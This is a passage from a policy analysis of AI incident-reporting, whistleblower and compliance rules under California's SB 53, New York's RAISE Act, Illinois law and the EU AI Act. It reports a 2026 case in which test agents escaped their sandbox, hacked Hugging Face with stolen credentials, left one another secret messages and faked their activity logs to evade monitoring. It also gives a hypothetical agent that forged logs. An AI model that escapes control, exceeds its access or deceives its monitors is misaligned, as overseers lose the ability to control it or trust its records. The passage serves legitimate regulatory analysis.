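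When the 24-hour rule applies, the developer must alert an authority suited to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. It is unclear from the text whether this alert replaces the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services, so the safe course is to send both.

### What the report contains and who can read it

California and New York require four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. For the forged logs, A could write:

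> On 1 March an AI agent that we were using internally altered its activity logs to hide unauthorised collection of passwords. We consider this a critical safety incident because the agent deceived us to evade monitoring and showed an ability that we had ruled out in our risk assessment.

These three sentences would satisfy the law, but an official could not tell from them whether the agent still had the passwords. For an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena would want to know, among other things, how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards the developer had switched off, how long it took to detect and stop the agents, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the developer. They recommend giving agencies the power to specify what reports must contain and to investigate afterwards.

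New York's new office can make rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable rulemaking power under SB 53.

In both states, a developer that learns more after filing a report "may" amend it, but neither reporting provision expressly requires an update, even if the developer reported one injury and later discovers thirty. Signatories of the EU Code must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The EU requirement suits AI incidents better because a company often needs weeks to reconstruct what an agent did.

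California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The office and the state's Attorney General can share these reports within the state government and with the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws.

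### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

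The attack doesn't seem to fit any of the three kinds of incident that require harm:

- **Access to weights.** The lawsuit alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if this let them reach a frontier model's weights, nobody is known to have been injured.
- **A catastrophic risk that materialised.** An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but no account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.
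- **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents on any ordinary meaning of the phrase, but again without any known death or bodily injury.

It is debatable whether the fourth kind applies. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and the facts public at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

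Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the false entries were meant to hide activity from OpenAI's monitoring, they are close to a textbook case of the deception the law describes.

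The exception for evaluations probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that.

Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the ways the statute lists that a catastrophe could occur. The condition also concerns risk, which depends on what such agents could do next time. An attack by about 700 agents that their developer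 failed to notice is evidence that the risk was higher than it had seemed, although a court could reasonably decide that it did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he could have considered the false logs only if OpenAI had told the office about them privately. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

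Neither Mission Local nor KQED mentions a report by OpenAI under SB 53. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it could have done so without a formal filing. Outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it no later than 21 July, when it announced its role, California's deadline was 5 August at the latest. If New York's law had been in force, its deadline would have been 24 July at the latest.

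OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were far more detailed than SB 53 would have required, but the company could decide what to leave out. The investigators looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, both of which a regulator would want to know.

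### Proposals for a wider definition

New York's original bill had a broader trigger. It required developers to report any known case of critical harm, and also certain events without harm if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it. Those events were:

- a frontier model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
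- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The theft of A's weights would probably have been reportable under this definition on the day A discovered it, since whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The Hugging Face attack would have matched the first and third events. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody would have had to prove deception. New York dropped this definition when it adopted California's.

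California is now moving in the opposite direction. In an order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the definition to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, according to Random Lengths News. CalMatters said the aim was to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The agencies published their answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). It recommends new powers over testing and shutdown, wider incident reporting, and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Until the Legislature acts, the old definition and the 15-day deadline remain.

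AI companies and their critics agree on part of this. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, and that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise it. Monitoring would address a weakness that a wider definition alone would not, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

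Monitoring takes substantial resources, however. OpenAI said that its stricter security for training and testing had required significant engineering work and computing power and had delayed research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that rules requiring such measures could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. His objection has some force for B, which would have to monitor every training run continuously on revenue of $120 million a year, but it is much weaker against a duty to report what a company already knows.

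### How broad the trigger should be

A narrow definition of a critical safety incident misses warnings. OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control that California's complaint cites, and most were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. But Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI has not given detailed information about dozens of them. The state learned the number only by investigating. Mission Local also describes incidents that SB 53 did not cover at Anthropic and Meta, and another in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Reuters made the German incident public.

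The definition also reflects an older idea that the danger comes after release. In its findings, the California Legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use their most capable models internally first, so incidents before release may become more common.

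Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection to SB 53's present rule is that developers must reach certain conclusions before they have to report. A developer often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, until somebody has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to let officials reach those conclusions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government understands about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if they caused no harm.

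The usual objection to a broad rule is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. Data protection law provides some evidence for this. In 2018 the European Union began requiring organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. A few months later, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they didn't need to report. Many organisations evidently preferred reporting too much to risking a penalty.

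But that law covers almost every organisation in Europe, while the frontier AI laws cover only a few companies. If ten developers each had 80 loss-of-control incidents a year, California would receive 800 reports, or about two a day. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, receives about 100,000 a year. Most describe mistakes and near misses that hurt nobody, and investigators value them because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash.

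The cost would also be manageable. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed reporting rules for about 316,000 organisations that run critical infrastructure. It expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, costing industry and government $2.6 billion in total, or about $12,000 per report. At that rate, 800 reports a year would cost about $10 million, far less than these companies spend on a single training run. The comparison is rough, since reconstructing what hundreds of agents did may take longer than investigating an ordinary hack, but the cost would have to be many times higher to seriously burden A.

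Deciding what counts as a loss of control is harder. In A's internal tests, agents got around a monitoring system in 3 of 200 attempts. If each success were a reportable incident, A could reduce its reports by testing less. The exception for tests designed to elicit bad behaviour prevents this. A wider definition should keep that exception and also exclude an agent that edits the wrong file and stops when told to. A workable rule would cover any agent that reaches a system it has no permission to use, continues after an instruction to stop, or disables its monitoring, outside a test of that behaviour. It would also cover all theft of frontier weights.

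Fear of liability is a more serious objection than the number of reports. OpenAI told the Attorney General about its incidents, and the figure, more than 80, now appears in a lawsuit against it. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, open companies will attract more scrutiny than secretive ones. Compulsory reporting reduces that disadvantage because competitors have to report too, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to interpret every doubtful event as outside the definition.

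American aviation separates reporting from punishment. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a suspension or fine, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure instead bars the government from basing enforcement on information it obtained only through a company's report.

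California could adopt the second method for incidents that harm no one outside the company. It would be harder to defend for an attack on another business, because the victim could rightly expect the state to use everything it knew. Even if reports are protected, the Attorney General should still be able to prove the same facts from other evidence. Otherwise, a company could report an incident to shield itself from a lawsuit.

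Confidentiality is easier to provide, and existing laws already provide much of it by exempting reports from public disclosure. But the reports may stay with an agency that lacks the expertise to use them. Arnold and Llerena argue that states should share reports with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and warn vulnerable companies about newly discovered software flaws. In the Hugging Face attack, the flaw that let the agents out was previously unknown, so other organisations could have been exposed to it too.

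The right deadline depends on how a critical safety incident is defined. Forty-eight hours is reasonable for stolen weights or an attack on an outside system, where a quick warning may limit the damage. For most other losses of control, the developer will know little after two days, and its engineers should be fixing the problem rather than drafting a report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, a fuller account once the company has resolved the incident, and regular summaries for less urgent events. California could combine these approaches by requiring a brief notice within 48 hours for the most serious events, a full report 30 days later, and a quarterly list of the rest.

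### The yearly public reports

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first report is not yet due, and the law does not specify how soon after 1 January 2027 the office must finish it.

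The first edition may contain very little. If the office applies the definition as it did in August, none of the known agent attacks will appear unless a company chose to report them. A count of zero could mean either that no incidents occurred or that companies failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

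Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If the office writes that one developer lost control of several hundred agents during a hacking test, informed readers will know which one. Removing enough detail to prevent this would leave little for outside researchers to learn from. The office could still publish the number of reports from developers and from the public, how many involved internal use, and how long companies took to file theirs. These figures would not identify anyone and would help the Legislature judge whether 15 days is too long.

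New York's first report is due from January 2028 and can be broader, because it must include both anonymised incidents and any other information on frontier model safety that the office considers relevant. Illinois must also produce an aggregated report from 1 January 2028, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat With Tough New* (2026).

Until then, the public will depend mainly on companies' own accounts, journalists and volunteer projects. The AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of harm from AI, has an entry on the Hugging Face attack that links to 12 reports and is updated with new findings. According to one update, outside researchers published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September, and OpenAI called it consistent with activity it was already investigating. The entry names the company and describes the attack, which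 the state's anonymised report can't do. But the database can include only incidents that somebody has made public, so mandatory reporting is a more promising source for those that companies keep to themselves.

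## Protecting employees who report dangers

Outsiders can't see most safety tests, the behaviour of agents in internal use, or near misses. California found out about most of OpenAI's losses of control only through an investigation, and officials rarely investigate a problem without a reason to suspect it, which an employee's report can provide.

SB 53 limits what a frontier developer may do to stop employees from reporting dangers or to punish them afterwards. It protects employees who report some facts that the company may lawfully keep to itself, such as a test showing that its model can help someone make a nerve agent. If the tester reasonably believes that releasing the model creates a specific and substantial danger of mass deaths, the company may not punish her for telling the Attorney General.

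### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

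In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid employees from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

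SB 53 meets only some of these demands. A developer may no longer use a contract to stop its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. But the law doesn't forbid agreements that stop them from criticising the company in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

### A disclosure under California law

Suppose an engineer who tests A's models for hacking ability discovers that the sales team ignored the identity checks in A's safety framework and gave unverified customers access to the advanced cyber functions a week early.

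SB 53 protects only covered employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester and a security engineer who guards the model weights clearly qualify, but a salesperson does not. It is unclear whether a researcher who trains models but doesn't assess their dangers qualifies, and the California Legislature gave no further guidance.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either that A's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that A has broken SB 53's rules for developers. Failing to follow a published framework breaks those rules, so the engineer doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. A vaguer framework would have protected her less, because the breach would have been harder to show.

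The law would protect her even if she were wrong, as long as her conclusion was reasonable given what she knew. For example, the sales team might have checked the customers through a system she couldn't see.

The law lists the people she may tell:

- the Attorney General, including through the office's whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- anyone with authority over her at A;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

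This list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Illinois includes its emergency management agency in the equivalent list. California's list also omits A's general counsel, unless that lawyer has authority over the engineer or is a covered employee. Both omissions look like drafting oversights, since an employee could naturally take a concern to either.

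A may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents her from making these disclosures, or enter into a contract that blocks reports protected by California's general whistleblower law. It can still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, for instance to stop her from giving its test problems to a competitor. A must also tell its covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice on display at all times and giving new and remote staff equivalent notice, or by informing employees in writing every year.

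An employee's report has the same exemption from the public records law as a company's incident report, and the Attorney General may share it with other officials on the same terms. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. But SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate what the employee reported or tell her the outcome.

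### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. A web portal that gives each report a case number would allow these updates without revealing the employee's name. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

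If the engineer accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, A doesn't have to share the report with the person accused. But SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid A's other directors from showing the report to an accused chief executive, so a careful company would add that prohibition to its own policy.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a violation. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. An employee who is sincere but careless could therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection from retaliation if A worked out who she was. If only five people can see the customer records, for example, A can probably guess who reported the missing identity checks.

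B has no duty to run such a channel because its revenue is too low. Its tester can go to her manager or the Attorney General, but her manager will know who she is.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and few had done so before it took effect. The Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies assessed that had published its full policy, and that it had done so after press reports about its restrictive exit terms. Anthropic had made a narrower public commitment in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The index mostly scores companies on disclosure, so it doesn't measure whether employees trust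 these channels. But a published policy at least lets employees find out who will investigate a report before they make one.

### A dismissal at developer A

The engineer tells her manager about the missing checks on 4 March and calls the Attorney General's hotline on 10 March. On 24 March A dismisses her, citing missed deadlines, and she sues.

The employee first has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her disclosures contributed to her dismissal. They don't have to be the main reason. She has a good performance review from January and a message in which her manager complains that she went outside the company, and she was dismissed two weeks after her call. A court would probably find this sufficient.

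A must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to her disclosures. This standard is much stricter than "more likely than not", though the law attaches no percentage to it. The outcome depends on what A can show:

| A's evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| In February, before she reported anything, A put her on a list of 30 redundancies, and it dismissed the other 29 as well | A wins |
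| She missed several deadlines, but three colleagues missed the same ones and kept their jobs | The engineer wins |
| Her manager considered dismissing her in February but made no decision, and the court thinks it 60% likely that A would have gone ahead | The engineer wins, though A would have won if it had only to show that this was more likely than not |

The company bears the heavier burden of proof because it has the personnel files and knows why it acted. With this burden, it will sometimes lose even when it would have dismissed the employee had they reported nothing.

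A lawsuit can take years, so the engineer may ask a court for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back while the case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that A broke the law. The court must consider whether her dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make A pay her legal fees. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) reads the section as leaving other remedies, such as lost wages, to existing law.

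Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her concerns were unrelated to her dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. There isn't enough public information to tell who is right. Either way, SB 53 might not have protected her, because a chatbot's danger to children would rarely count as a catastrophic risk.

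### Who and what California leaves out

The salesperson who opened the cyber functions can still report the breach. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of its own rules. SB 53's limit on which employees it covers therefore matters most when a danger involves no violation of law. If the salesperson learns of the nerve agent test at B, neither law protects him for reporting the danger alone.

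Contractors have less protection than employees. SB 53 and the Illinois AI law both limit the definition of a covered employee to employees, and neither mentions contractors. Crowell & Moring nevertheless wrote that Illinois protects contractors and affiliates, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* made a similar claim about contractors in California. The omission is serious because outside testers may know more about a model's dangers than most staff. If a tester at the outside firm that examined developer A's model warned the Attorney General and A cancelled the contract, SB 53 would not help. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm.

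SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A current employee who did the same could not rely on SB 53 if the company dismissed them. A good reason for the limit is that nobody can take back a published description of how to remove a model's safeguards. But the limit leaves an employee with no other protected way to report the danger if officials ignore her report. Journalists have also revealed incidents that companies kept quiet, as Reuters did when it reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

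The largest gap concerns dangers that are serious but break no law and are too small to count as catastrophic. Suppose a tester at A thinks a new model could help someone poison a town's water supply and kill 20 people. If A has followed its framework, she can't point to a violation, and 20 deaths are below SB 53's threshold of more than 50. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee should not have to identify a broken law before warning the government about a grave danger. They prefer the standard in the law for federal employees, which protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. SB 53 uses almost the same words but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

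### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois will protect the tester in the water example. The AI law that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026 copies most of California's section, including the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. Taken alone, it is weaker than SB 53 because it leaves out the rules on burden of proof, temporary orders and legal fees, and creates no right for individuals to sue.

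But the state's general Whistleblower Act is broader. It already forbids employers to retaliate against any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. The employee needs only to believe in good faith that the danger exists, and it doesn't have to involve a violation of law. Employees can sue under the act. Both the tester and a salesperson who learned of the problem could therefore report a danger that threatens 20 people.

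The AI law also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. Unlike most of the act's other protections, this clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper, but a court might read it more narrowly in light of the rest of the act. The clause takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to review their whistleblower policies, notices and anonymous channels to prepare.

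New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions, as Gluck notes, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for people who fear physical harm or the destruction of evidence.

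The EU has a general Whistleblower Directive from 2019, which member states carry out through national laws. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends it to breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it had a legitimate reason for its action. California's test is harder for the employee, who must first show a link between the report and the harm.

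The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. People may go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report within the time allowed, usually three months, or if they have good reason to believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. California could adopt a similar rule, which would keep confidential reporting as the normal route but let employees go public if officials did nothing.

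The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law. This limit matters less than it would in California because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger is therefore probably breaking the law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

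### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. He argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from coming forward. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups have backed the bill.

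The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has no compute or revenue threshold. It would protect staff at A, B and C alike, and it covers contractors and former workers. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

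The last item would protect an engineer who warned that A's unreleased weights were easy to steal, before anyone stole them. Protected reports include those made to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress and company managers, but not those made to the press.

An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days. The burden of proof would follow the rules for airline whistleblowers, which have the same two stages as California's. An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could remove these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

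The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Federal protection would matter more if Congress replaced the state frontier laws, as a House proposal described in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) would do.

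| Law | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Disclosures to the press | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only catastrophic risks | No | In force |
| California, general law | All employees | No | No | In force |
| Illinois, AI law | Same employees as SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks | No | From January 2027 |
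| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | All employees | Yes | Arguable for breaches of the AI law | In force; AI clause from January 2027 |
| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes | No | In force |
| EU directive | Workers, former workers and contractors | No | In limited cases | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No | Pending |

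### Evidence from corporate fraud

The frontier AI laws are too new to show whether these protections make employees speak up. The best evidence comes from studies of financial misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about one in six, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

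Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where the False Claims Act often lets whistleblowers collect a share of what the government recovers from a fraud, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards may not explain the difference, since health care differs from other industries in many other ways. The study also could include only frauds that somebody had discovered.

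Neither the state AI laws nor the federal bill offers rewards, and the model used for financial fraud would be hard to copy. Fraud usually involves money that the government can recover and share, but preventing an AI disaster doesn't produce any. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A legislature that wanted to use rewards would have to raise the penalties or pay a fixed sum from public funds.

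Fraud is also illegal by definition, whereas an AI tester may have to judge whether an ambiguous result is dangerous. Staying anonymous is harder for the tester too, because only a handful of people may know about a particular safety test, while a large company has many accountants. The fraud research still gives legislators a reason to doubt that protection from dismissal is enough. An employee with millions of dollars in company shares can keep her job and still lose a lot of money, for example if her warning delays a stock market listing.

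### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. A's engineer knows the 40 hacking problems and how A's monitoring works, and both would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports made through confidential routes. The Attorney General must also weigh the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. In most cases the engineer can explain the problem without revealing anything valuable. She needs to say that unverified customers had access from a certain date, but she doesn't need to send the test problems.

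SB 53 protects employees for "disclosing" information but doesn't specify whether they may copy internal documents to support a report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law might not qualify. The pending federal whistleblower bill would protect only a "lawful act", so it may not protect that employee either. Congress could extend the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

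Employees can also be wrong, as when an engineer sees one alarming test result without knowing about the safeguards another team has added. Her report could take up weeks of management time. An employee who expects to be dismissed might also file a report to make dismissal harder. The reasonable cause requirement excludes the weakest claims, and A may still discipline that employee for unrelated conduct while a temporary order is in force. Because reports to the Attorney General are confidential, a mistaken one doesn't alarm customers or investors.

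Some evidence suggests that rewards don't mainly attract baseless claims. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits under the False Claims Act when financial incentives were stronger. The government also investigated the cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. The AI laws offer no rewards, so employees of AI developers have even less reason to invent a danger. Honest mistakes will be more common, and an official with technical expertise can often resolve one by asking the company for the missing test results.

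## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Someone inspecting developer A could ask whether it published the documents the law requires, whether it followed them, and whether doing so was enough to control the risk. In its safety framework, A promises to check the identity of customers who use the model's advanced cyber functions. A could publish that promise on time while its sales team ignored it. It could also check every customer and still supply a criminal gang that had bought someone else's verified account.

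Anyone can check whether a framework is online and covers the ten matters in SB 53. An inspector needs A's records to find out whether A checked its customers. To judge whether those checks were enough, the inspector also needs access to the model and a standard of acceptable risk, which none of the three states has set.

| Law | Did the developer publish its documents? | Did it follow them? | Did it control the risk? |
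|---|---|---|---|
| California | Penalty if not | Penalty if not, but no routine inspection | No standard |
| New York, from 2027 | Penalty if not; an office can require more disclosure | Penalty if not, but no audit | No standard |
| Illinois | Penalty if not; yearly audit from 2028 | Penalty if not; yearly audit from 2028 | No standard |
| EU AI Act | Fine if required documents are missing | The European Commission can demand records | Providers must reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can test the model |

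The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a provider has promised. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and to require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. New York's original bill would have banned unreasonable risk, leaving a similar judgement to the courts.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois will now start requiring audits two years earlier than California had planned.

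### What starts in 2027 and what starts in 2028

Summaries of the Illinois law differ on its timetable. The comparison chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives dates only for the disclosure statement, the framework and the audit, so a reader could conclude that nothing else starts in 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that "certain obligations" follow a year later.

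The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed postpones only the framework and audit duties. The other duties begin when the act takes effect.

| Illinois duty | Who owes it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the ban on false statements | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
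| Summaries of risk from internal use, and the anonymous reporting channel | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if later |

If A releases a model in 2027, its Illinois transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. In practice A can use its California framework, because Illinois defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The state's own first yearly report on incidents is due by 1 January 2029, not in 2028 as Hoodline reported.

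If developer B's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Under the 90-day rule, it would have to hire auditors from 1 April.

### What an auditor does

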